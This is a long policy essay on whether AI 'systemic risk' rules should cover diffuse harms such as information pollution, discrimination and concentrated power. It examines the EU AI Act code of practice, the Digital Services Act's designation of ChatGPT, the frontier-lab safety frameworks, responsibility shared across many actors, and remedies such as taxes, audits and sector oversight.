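The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, and persuasion and manipulation. The second draft, in December, narrowed this risk to illegal discrimination. The third, published on March 11, 2025, reduced the main list to four risks and moved discrimination to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. That list also included risks to privacy, freedom of expression and other fundamental rights.

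Civil society groups, including the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, criticised the draft code for making work on most harms to rights optional. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting process because it thought the code failed to protect people's access to reliable information.

Later that month, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to use a code of practice to narrow a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed on. Their legal argument is strong, since a code can explain how to meet an obligation but can't repeal part of it. The Act's definition names fundamental rights but not biological weapons.

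The drafters also had a case for leaving discrimination to another part of the law. Discrimination usually occurs when someone puts a model to a particular use, such as ranking job applicants, and the AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of that kind. The company that screens applicants also knows far more about them than the model's developer does. However, the EU has since postponed most of those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, which removes some of the protection against discrimination, at least for now.

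### What the final code requires

The final text, published in July 2025, is a compromise. Every company that signs must assess four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation.

The company must also list other risks that could be systemic. The code gives examples, including risks to non-discrimination, freedom of expression and information, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentration of power and false content. It doesn't mention income inequality or cultural variety, though a company could consider them under "society as a whole". The company then examines each risk and decides whether it is systemic, so it has to consider diffuse harms but can conclude that none qualifies.

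Besides the essential conditions taken from the Act, the code lists six characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, and diffuse harms fit only some of them. A decline in public trust fits at least three, because it grows with a model's reach, can set off other problems and is hard to reverse. It fits two others badly, since it doesn't happen fast and a few people can't easily cause it alone. It is uncertain whether it fits the sixth, which is that the risk increases with a model's capabilities.

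If a company identifies a diffuse harm as systemic, it must gather evidence, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and monitor the model after release. The code's suggested methods include surveys, community consultations and studies of a model's effects on people, which suit slow harms better than laboratory tests do. The company must set measurable tiers of capability for each of the four specified risks, but for other risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility partly answers the objection that no pre-release test can measure diffuse harms.

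Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company that identifies a systemic risk can't release the model until it judges the risk acceptable. The company therefore has a commercial reason to decide that a doubtful risk isn't systemic. The AI Office, which supervises these models, can question that decision because it receives the company's framework and its report on each model. The code also recognises the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely, and the AI Office could cite this in challenging the company's decision.

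Harmful manipulation is the one specified risk that directly concerns the information environment. The code describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. This would clearly cover a government that used a model to mislead voters, but it might not cover thousands of unrelated people selling bad products, because nobody planned the overall effect. The category also excludes unintentional errors in news answers, newspapers' loss of readers, and a growing sameness in what people write.

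Incident reporting has a similar limit. Signatories must tell the AI Office about serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They may give approximate start and end dates if the exact ones are unclear, so the code can cover harm that unfolds over months. But somebody still has to recognise an incident and identify the people it affected.

### Enforcement so far

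The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Four months is too short to show how the AI Office will treat a company that finds no systemic risks beyond the specified four. Enforcement will also depend heavily on staffing, and the chairs who drafted the safety chapter supported proposals for 100 people in the AI safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the whole Act.

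OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the full code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The Act's definition is wider than the code's list of four risks, so a company that refuses the code must still consider risks to society as a whole.

### The Digital Services Act

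Another European law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), already requires companies to assess diffuse harms to the information environment. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these services must assess each year any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public security and public health. They must also assess effects on fundamental rights, including media freedom and pluralism, and on users' physical and mental well-being. They must then reduce the risks they find, and independent auditors check their work.

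These are also "systemic risks" under the DSA, but the term is broader there than in the AI Act. A risk doesn't have to be specific to advanced technology, involve a single incident or reach a minimum loss. If the flood of false content spread through a very large platform, the platform would have to consider it, even if people wrote all of it without AI.

Until recently, the law applied to AI assistants only indirectly. It covered Grok, for example, because Grok is part of the social network X, which the European Commission designated as a very large online platform in 2023. In January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who contrasted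 Grok with ChatGPT, which isn't part of a social network and works more like a search engine.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

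It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, describes it as covering "the part of ChatGPT that retrieves, not the part that talks". Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function may still count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. This matters for persuasion because a model can argue about immigration for ten minutes without searching the web.

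Search is the more important part for newspapers. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers, since the law lists harm to media pluralism as a risk. Approved researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers have so far had to estimate that effect without companies' own records, so access to them could improve the evidence considerably.

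The DSA doesn't require companies to assess inequality, and it covers loss of skill only where this affects something on its list, such as well-being. The EU deals with the market power of large technology firms mainly through competition law and the Digital Markets Act. That act doesn't list generative AI among the services it covers, but it does list search engines, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could eventually come under it.

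A wide duty to assess also doesn't guarantee much change, and the Commission has so far done little to enforce the DSA against slow damage. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the law. Its first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue check marks, a poor advertising database and restrictions on researchers' access to data. Those breaches are much easier to prove than damage to civic discourse. The Commission opened a case against TikTok over risks to elections in December 2024, after Romania's presidential vote was annulled, but even that case concerned one election in one country.

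Even so, the DSA is the clearest existing example of the separate laws that the fourth camp wants for diffuse harms.

### Three company frameworks

The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all cover biological and chemical weapons and the use of AI to speed up AI research. The companies differ on whether these frameworks should also cover a model's power over people's beliefs.

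| Company | Framework | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Included in 2023, dropped in April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Added in September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Considered in 2024, not included |

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, including persuasion. A model was rated medium for persuasion if it could write content about as persuasive as typical human writing, and high if it could match the best professional campaigners. OpenAI promised not to release a model that was still rated high in any category with safeguards in place. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o low in the other three categories but medium for persuasion, because the model's written text narrowly crossed the threshold.

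So persuasion was briefly the category in which OpenAI's main model stood closest to the limit, and the company removed it eight months later. OpenAI's stated reason, that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, could hold even if the timing looks suspicious. The 2025 version requires a harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and also "net new", meaning that the danger goes beyond what was possible with older tools. A flood of false content doesn't easily meet either requirement, since people have always spread lies and can usually correct them over time. The old "high" level was also hard to apply, because there was no agreed way to compare a chatbot with a great campaigner.

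Google DeepMind reached a different result partly by defining the danger more narrowly. Its threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts", causing harm on a severe scale. The company's stated reason for adding the threshold was to put its earlier research on manipulation into practice. The EU's code of practice, which Google had signed, may also have influenced the decision. It was published two months earlier and lists harmful manipulation among its four specified risks.

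The narrower definition makes testing easier. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments in which models tried to influence the choices of about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India on subjects such as money and health. A model's success on one subject didn't reliably predict its success on another. A company that relied on a single overall score for manipulation could therefore miss a serious danger in one subject.

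The threshold covers only part of what worries people about the information environment. It could apply to a model that talks people out of a vaccine or into a ruinous investment, but not to one that makes small mistakes when it summarizes the news for a billion people. The lower thresholds that Google DeepMind added in April 2026 don't change this, because they still concern dangerous abilities, and many diffuse harms don't come from one.

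Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in its October 2024 policy, but made no commitments about them because it considered the ability "not yet sufficiently understood". Better research could remove that objection, so Anthropic's reasoning leaves more room for a later change than OpenAI's does. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it kept the focus on weapons, automated research and sabotage by AI systems.

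None of the three frameworks has a threshold for unemployment, concentrated wealth or cultural sameness. The companies address some diffuse harms elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict political influence campaigns in their rules for users, and Anthropic publishes data on how people use its models at work. But rules for users limit what customers may do after a model is released, while a safety framework can stop the company from releasing it. Moving a harm from one document to the other therefore changes whether the company has committed to withholding a model because of it.

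OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, but European law has partly reversed that decision. By signing the code of practice that summer, OpenAI agreed to assess harmful manipulation, a closely related risk, for the European market and to define measurable tiers for it. Anthropic made the same commitment, which applies whether or not a company's own framework mentions manipulation.

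California's law is unlikely to have the same effect. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires a large developer to follow its published framework and to explain any material change within 30 days. But the law defines that framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines narrowly. If Google DeepMind dropped manipulation from its framework, it could argue that most of what it removed was never part of the framework that California enforces.

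## Who becomes answerable under a wider definition

Under the narrow definition, mainly attackers and a handful of companies are answerable for a catastrophe. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, its developer could have tested it and added safeguards, which is why laws such as SB 53 put their heaviest duties on the few developers of the most capable models.

Diffuse harms involve many more people and organizations, and these differ for each harm. Search engines, publishers and advertisers affect the information environment. Employers, investors and tax authorities affect who gets the income from AI, while schools and hospitals affect which skills people keep. Anyone who wants a wider definition therefore has to choose which harms to include before deciding who should answer for them.

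### The actors a wider definition adds

A false article that nobody sees does little damage, and platforms and search services decide what people see. They can rank mass-produced pages lower, label them or remove them. *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 3/6* leaves much of this work to them, because nobody can persuade spammers to make their software safe. *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 6/6* also recommends that they weigh the drawbacks of advertising, which rewards holding people's attention, against those of subscriptions.

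Companies that deploy AI decide how it affects particular people. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide AI risks by Critch and Russell, includes a fictional story in which employers use a free program to screen out applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some steal to get by. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, so the arrests seem to confirm its predictions.

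Each employer in the story only wants to avoid a bad hire, but any of them could interview some rejected applicants to check the program's predictions. A company that sells such software to many employers could do more. In 2025 a federal judge allowed job applicants over 40 to pursue age discrimination claims together against Workday, which sells screening software, although other companies had made the hiring decisions. In the media, publishers choose whether to replace reporters with generated text, and advertisers pay for the result, often without knowing it.

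Cloud companies supply computing power for AI and know how much capacity each customer rents, but usually not whether the customer is producing medical summaries or fake reviews. They can check who their customers are and cut off known spammers. Suppliers of data, such as journalists and programmers, are often victims too, but some can withhold new work. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI companies' data-collecting programs by default on new sites.

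Investors fund a company and share its profits. Limited liability limits their losses to what they paid for their shares, however much harm the company does, but they can press for changes. In January 2018, two large Apple shareholders asked the company to give parents more control over children's phone use. Apple released a tool for limiting screen time that September, though it may already have been planning one.

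Governments can tax, fund and regulate everyone else on the list, but they also produce propaganda. Reuters revealed in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts during the pandemic to disparage China's COVID-19 vaccine to Filipinos. Text generators would make a similar campaign much cheaper today. A government can stop its own campaigns without regulating anyone.

Ordinary users request content, share it and let their skills lapse, but most of them contribute very little to the harm. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 0.1% of the American voters they followed on Twitter in 2016 shared nearly 80% of the links to fake news sources. The Delphi panel rated users among the most vulnerable actors, so a rule that relied mainly on their vigilance would put much of the burden on the people it was meant to protect.

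### The problem of many hands

Under ordinary fault rules, a person is answerable if they broke a duty and the harm wouldn't have happened without them. A diffuse harm may have no such person, because each contribution may be lawful and removing any one of them may leave the harm almost unchanged. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which dealt with officials who each contribute a little to a government's decision. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by van de Poel, Royakkers, Zwart and colleagues, defines it as a situation in which one can reasonably hold a group morally responsible for an outcome, but not any of its members.

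Thompson thought that people gave up on individual responsibility too easily, and Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, agree. They count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of acts that would have been enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a false story convinces a town once 60 websites carry it, and 100 do. If any one site had not carried it, the town would still have believed it, so under the usual test none of them is a cause. But each site belongs to many groups of exactly 60, and each group would have been enough to convince the town only with all its members. Under Braham and van Hees's test, all 100 sites therefore count as causes, and the operators of each are responsible if they could reasonably have acted otherwise.

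This argument solves the moral puzzle better than the legal one, because a court would still have to divide a small loss for each reader among 100 publishers and ask what each publisher knew. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company using an AI system may not know its risks. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may appear only when several companies' components interact. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interviews in which engineers took responsibility only for the parts they directly controlled. The law can leave similar gaps. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that outside companies make many of the tools AI agents depend on, and that the EU's AI Act does not treat these companies as providers of models or AI systems.

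A regulator can sometimes act without finding a culprit. TASRA's main historical example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and briefly cut the value of American shares by over $1 trillion. Five weeks later, regulators approved a rule that pauses trading in a share whose price moves too fast. Prosecutors took another five years to charge a trader whose fake orders they said had contributed to the crash, and the pause would have been useful whether or not they found him.

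### One false story, from model to advertiser

*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media bought established news sites and filled them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month to attract readers through Google and other platforms. The company claimed more than 50 million monthly page views in 2025.

Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, cite figures on low-quality sites of AI-generated content from DoubleVerify, a company that measures advertising. DoubleVerify found more than five times as many of these sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Monthly requests for advertisements on their pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports a count of more than 15,000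 AI-generated news sites in French.

Suppose a site of this kind publishes a false story that a town's hospital is closing its emergency department. The story gets 100,000 readers and earns $500 from advertising. Calling the hospital to check would have taken about $10 of somebody's time. If every reader instead spent two minutes checking, they would use more than 3,300 hours, worth about $67,000 at $20 an hour.

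| Who | What they could do | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Question a customer who orders thousands of news articles without sources | The customer can switch to a model it runs itself |
| Publisher | Phone the hospital | Checking costs more than a typical article earns |
| Search service or news feed | Rank the whole site lower | Honest small sites may lose readers too |
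| Advertising exchange | Stop selling the site's space | Another exchange may take it |
| Advertiser | Buy space only on approved sites | It may pay more to reach the same people |
| Reader | Look for a second source | Most people won't, and the total cost is huge |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often charge the cost of an accident to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For this one story, that is the publisher, which knows that nobody phoned the hospital. Google similarly wants a person to check AI-written material before it appears, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*.

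But suppose the site publishes 5,000 articles a month and earns an average of $5 from each. Checking them all at $10 each would cost $50,000 a month, twice what they bring in. A publisher that had to check everything would stop publishing most of it. That might be a good result, but a regulator would struggle to impose it on thousands of sites, many of them anonymous or abroad. Brown Brothers Media did halt publishing after the Futurism investigation, at least for a time, as Harrison Dupré and Christian report in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026), but journalists can't investigate 15,000 sites one by one.

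Search services can deal with such stories in bulk more easily, because one decision about a site affects everything it publishes. Google's spam policy covers pages that a site mass-produces mainly to manipulate search rankings. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*, notes that the policy applies whether AI or people wrote the pages. Google is also extending its defences to Discover, a feed of suggested articles. Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, describes company slides showing that the feed uses Search's signals for low-quality AI content. These systems can act on signs that a site is a content mill without checking whether the hospital is closing.

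Advertisers could also do a lot at little cost. In 2023 the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, found that the average automated campaign it studied ran on 44,000 websites, and that 15% of the money went to sites that existed mainly to show advertisements. No marketing department can inspect that many sites, but it can choose a few hundred to advertise on. At an assumed $2 per thousand advertisements, all the requests that DoubleVerify counted in September would have brought in only about $1.7 million.

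The developer is less able to stop this story than it first seems. Its model may have no way to check whether the hospital is closing, and a large order for articles isn't proof of wrongdoing, since the Associated Press has automated its company earnings reports since 2014. A rule that widened the list of harms but still applied only to the most advanced developers would therefore miss the companies that could stop the story most easily.

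### Matching remedies to harms

A tax is the standard economic remedy for an externality. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) proposes a tax alongside two other remedies, because its model contains three separate failures. Producers of poor content ignore the harm it does, platforms profit from promoting it, and readers check too little because much of the benefit of checking goes to other people. The tax on low-quality content would equal the damage that one more unit does. Platforms would also have a legal duty to consider their users' interests, and labels showing where content came from would be compulsory.

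In the simulation, the tax alone reduced the share of attention going to low-quality content from 77% to 66%, but raised total welfare by less than 1%. A combination of policies raised welfare by 2.3%, though the low-quality share hardly fell and trust declined. The simulation represented the tax as an increase in the platform's cut of all advertising income, including income from good journalism, so we can learn little from these results about a real tax on poor content.

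The main objection to such a tax is that somebody has to decide what counts as low quality, and Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that such measures could lead to censorship or discriminatory enforcement. A government could avoid that judgement by taxing all digital advertising, as the economist Paul Romer has proposed for targeted advertisements. But honest publishers and content mills would then pay the same rate, so neither would have a new reason to check its facts.

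Liability by market share, which California's Supreme Court used in the DES case, suits harms to victims' finances or health. If a court attributed $100 million of fraud losses to chatbots, a company with 40% of the market would pay $40 million, and no one would have to prove which model wrote which message. But DES pills were all made to the same formula, while chatbots differ, so a company that spent heavily on preventing fraud would pay as much as an equally large rival that spent nothing. American courts have mostly refused to extend the rule to products that vary in danger, such as guns.

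Competition policy targets concentrated power, and Carvalho calls it a critical tool. It could also make other remedies more effective, since *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that companies with great market power can escape rules that formally apply to them. But more competition may worsen other diffuse harms, because companies that compete harder for attention have more reason to flatter users and less money for safety work. Competition cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. Nearly five years later, a judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to change the market.

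Sharing the gains addresses concentrated income more directly. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and a government could do the same with taxes on AI profits or with shares in AI companies. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The main difficulty is that taxes are national and the losses may fall abroad, so an American dividend would not help a call-centre worker in Manila. A company might also break a voluntary promise once the sum became enormous.

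Vincent and colleagues want the people who supply information to bargain as a group. One journalist or programmer has almost no bargaining power, because a model would be nearly as good without her work. If thousands pooled their rights in a joint organisation, it could negotiate payment, limits on how AI companies use the material, and reports on that use. Members would also have to stop AI companies from obtaining the same material elsewhere for free. Under the plan, researchers would estimate how much each body of data improves a model, so that the organisation can tell whether an offer is fair.

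Vincent and colleagues consider ordinary regulation and openly available models inadequate alternatives to their plan. They expect AI companies to use their political influence against regulation, and they doubt that open models would spread power widely, since profiting from them still takes capital. Antitrust law is the first obstacle to the plan, because competitors who agree on a price can look like a cartel. They therefore ask regulators for a safe harbour, a clear statement that such joint ventures are lawful. They also concede that suppliers could become too powerful and create "labor cartel" conditions.

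The more immediate problem is that the buyer can refuse to pay. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there. An AI company could likewise use older text or another supplier. Bargaining seems most promising for producers whose new work is hard to replace, such as news agencies, and least promising for people who answer strangers' questions online. High prices might also protect the largest AI companies from rivals who can't afford them.

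Platform audits, which European law already requires, suit harms that outsiders can't see without a company's records. An auditor could check how often a feed shows mass-produced articles, or whether the company acted on its own research into users' well-being. But an audit may test paperwork rather than harm, especially when the company chooses and pays the auditor. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, partly because the law let employers decide whether it applied to them.

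### Sector bodies and central oversight

A government cannot tell from any of these remedies whether several small harms are building up at once. Kasirzadeh proposes two levels of oversight for her two kinds of existential risk. For decisive risks, she wants central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she suggests a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find.

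A health regulator, for example, might notice that doctors were losing the ability to work without AI, while a cybersecurity agency saw more attacks on hospitals. Neither trend alone might justify emergency action, but the network could recognize that they were more dangerous together. It would not have to decide whether lost skills are a catastrophe in their own right.

Kasirzadeh briefly compares these bodies to financial regulators, and governments have tried something similar since the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, the American insurer AIG had sold vast amounts of protection against defaults through a unit that no regulator supervised closely. In 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the main financial regulators to look for dangers that span their separate areas of responsibility. The Federal Reserve supervises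 the largest banks more strictly, much as Kasirzadeh's central body would supervise the most capable models. The EU set up a similar board, which can issue warnings and require the recipients to act or explain why they haven't.

The record of financial regulation is mixed. The American council placed four companies, including the insurer MetLife, under stricter supervision. MetLife challenged the decision in court and won in 2016, and by the end of 2018 none of the four remained under that supervision. Noticing a problem also doesn't guarantee action, as Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023.

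AI's sector bodies would start with less information and fewer powers than bank supervisors. Banks must report loans and losses in standard forms, while AI companies publish much of their usage data voluntarily. A media regulator that sees trust falling also has no equivalent of a bank supervisor's power to demand more capital. Kasirzadeh explains how her network would detect a build-up of harm but not who would have to respond. The network could start with the warning signs and thresholds that the Singapore conference paper recommends, and each body could use the powers it already has.

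### Diluted duties and policed speech

A longer list of responsible actors gives each of them more others to blame. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. A developer whose model helped with a cyberattack might argue that the cloud company, the investors and the victim's own security staff were responsible too. If a regulator treated responsibility as a fixed amount to divide among them, each added party would reduce the developer's share.

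*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends assigning responsibility by each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, without reducing the duties of the company using the system. One case shows that holding one actor answerable need not excuse another. In January 2024, a political consultant arranged for thousands of voters in New Hampshire to receive calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, paid $1 million.

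The simplest way to avoid diluting developers' existing duties on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control is to leave those duties unchanged and write separate ones for everyone else. Officials could still be stretched too thinly. An agency with 50 staff that had to supervise every advertiser and employer as well as the leading developers would do both jobs badly, so new duties need new staff or an existing agency that already knows the sector.

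Governments may also use a duty to protect the information environment as an excuse to silence critics. In 2017, Germany passed a law that required large social media companies to remove illegal content, often within 24 hours. Justitia, a Danish think tank, later found that more than 20 countries had adopted or proposed similar rules, including Russia and Venezuela, where courts protect government critics much less than German courts do. A government that runs its own propaganda has a particular interest in deciding what counts as information pollution. *AI as a Civilizational Risk Part 3/6* warns against letting spam detection become another political issue, and the last part of the series says that governments would have to regulate themselves.

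Rules about conduct carry less of this risk than rules about truth. Lingo's offence was failing to verify properly who was calling, so the commission didn't have to judge what the recording said about the election. Laws against fake reviews, hidden payments and mass-produced sites with invented writers would apply to people of any political view. They would not cover a sincere person who spreads a false rumour. Officials could still enforce them mainly against political opponents. Courts and an independent regulator that publishes its decisions would make such abuse easier to see, but countries without them have good reason to leave this part of the wider definition out of their laws.
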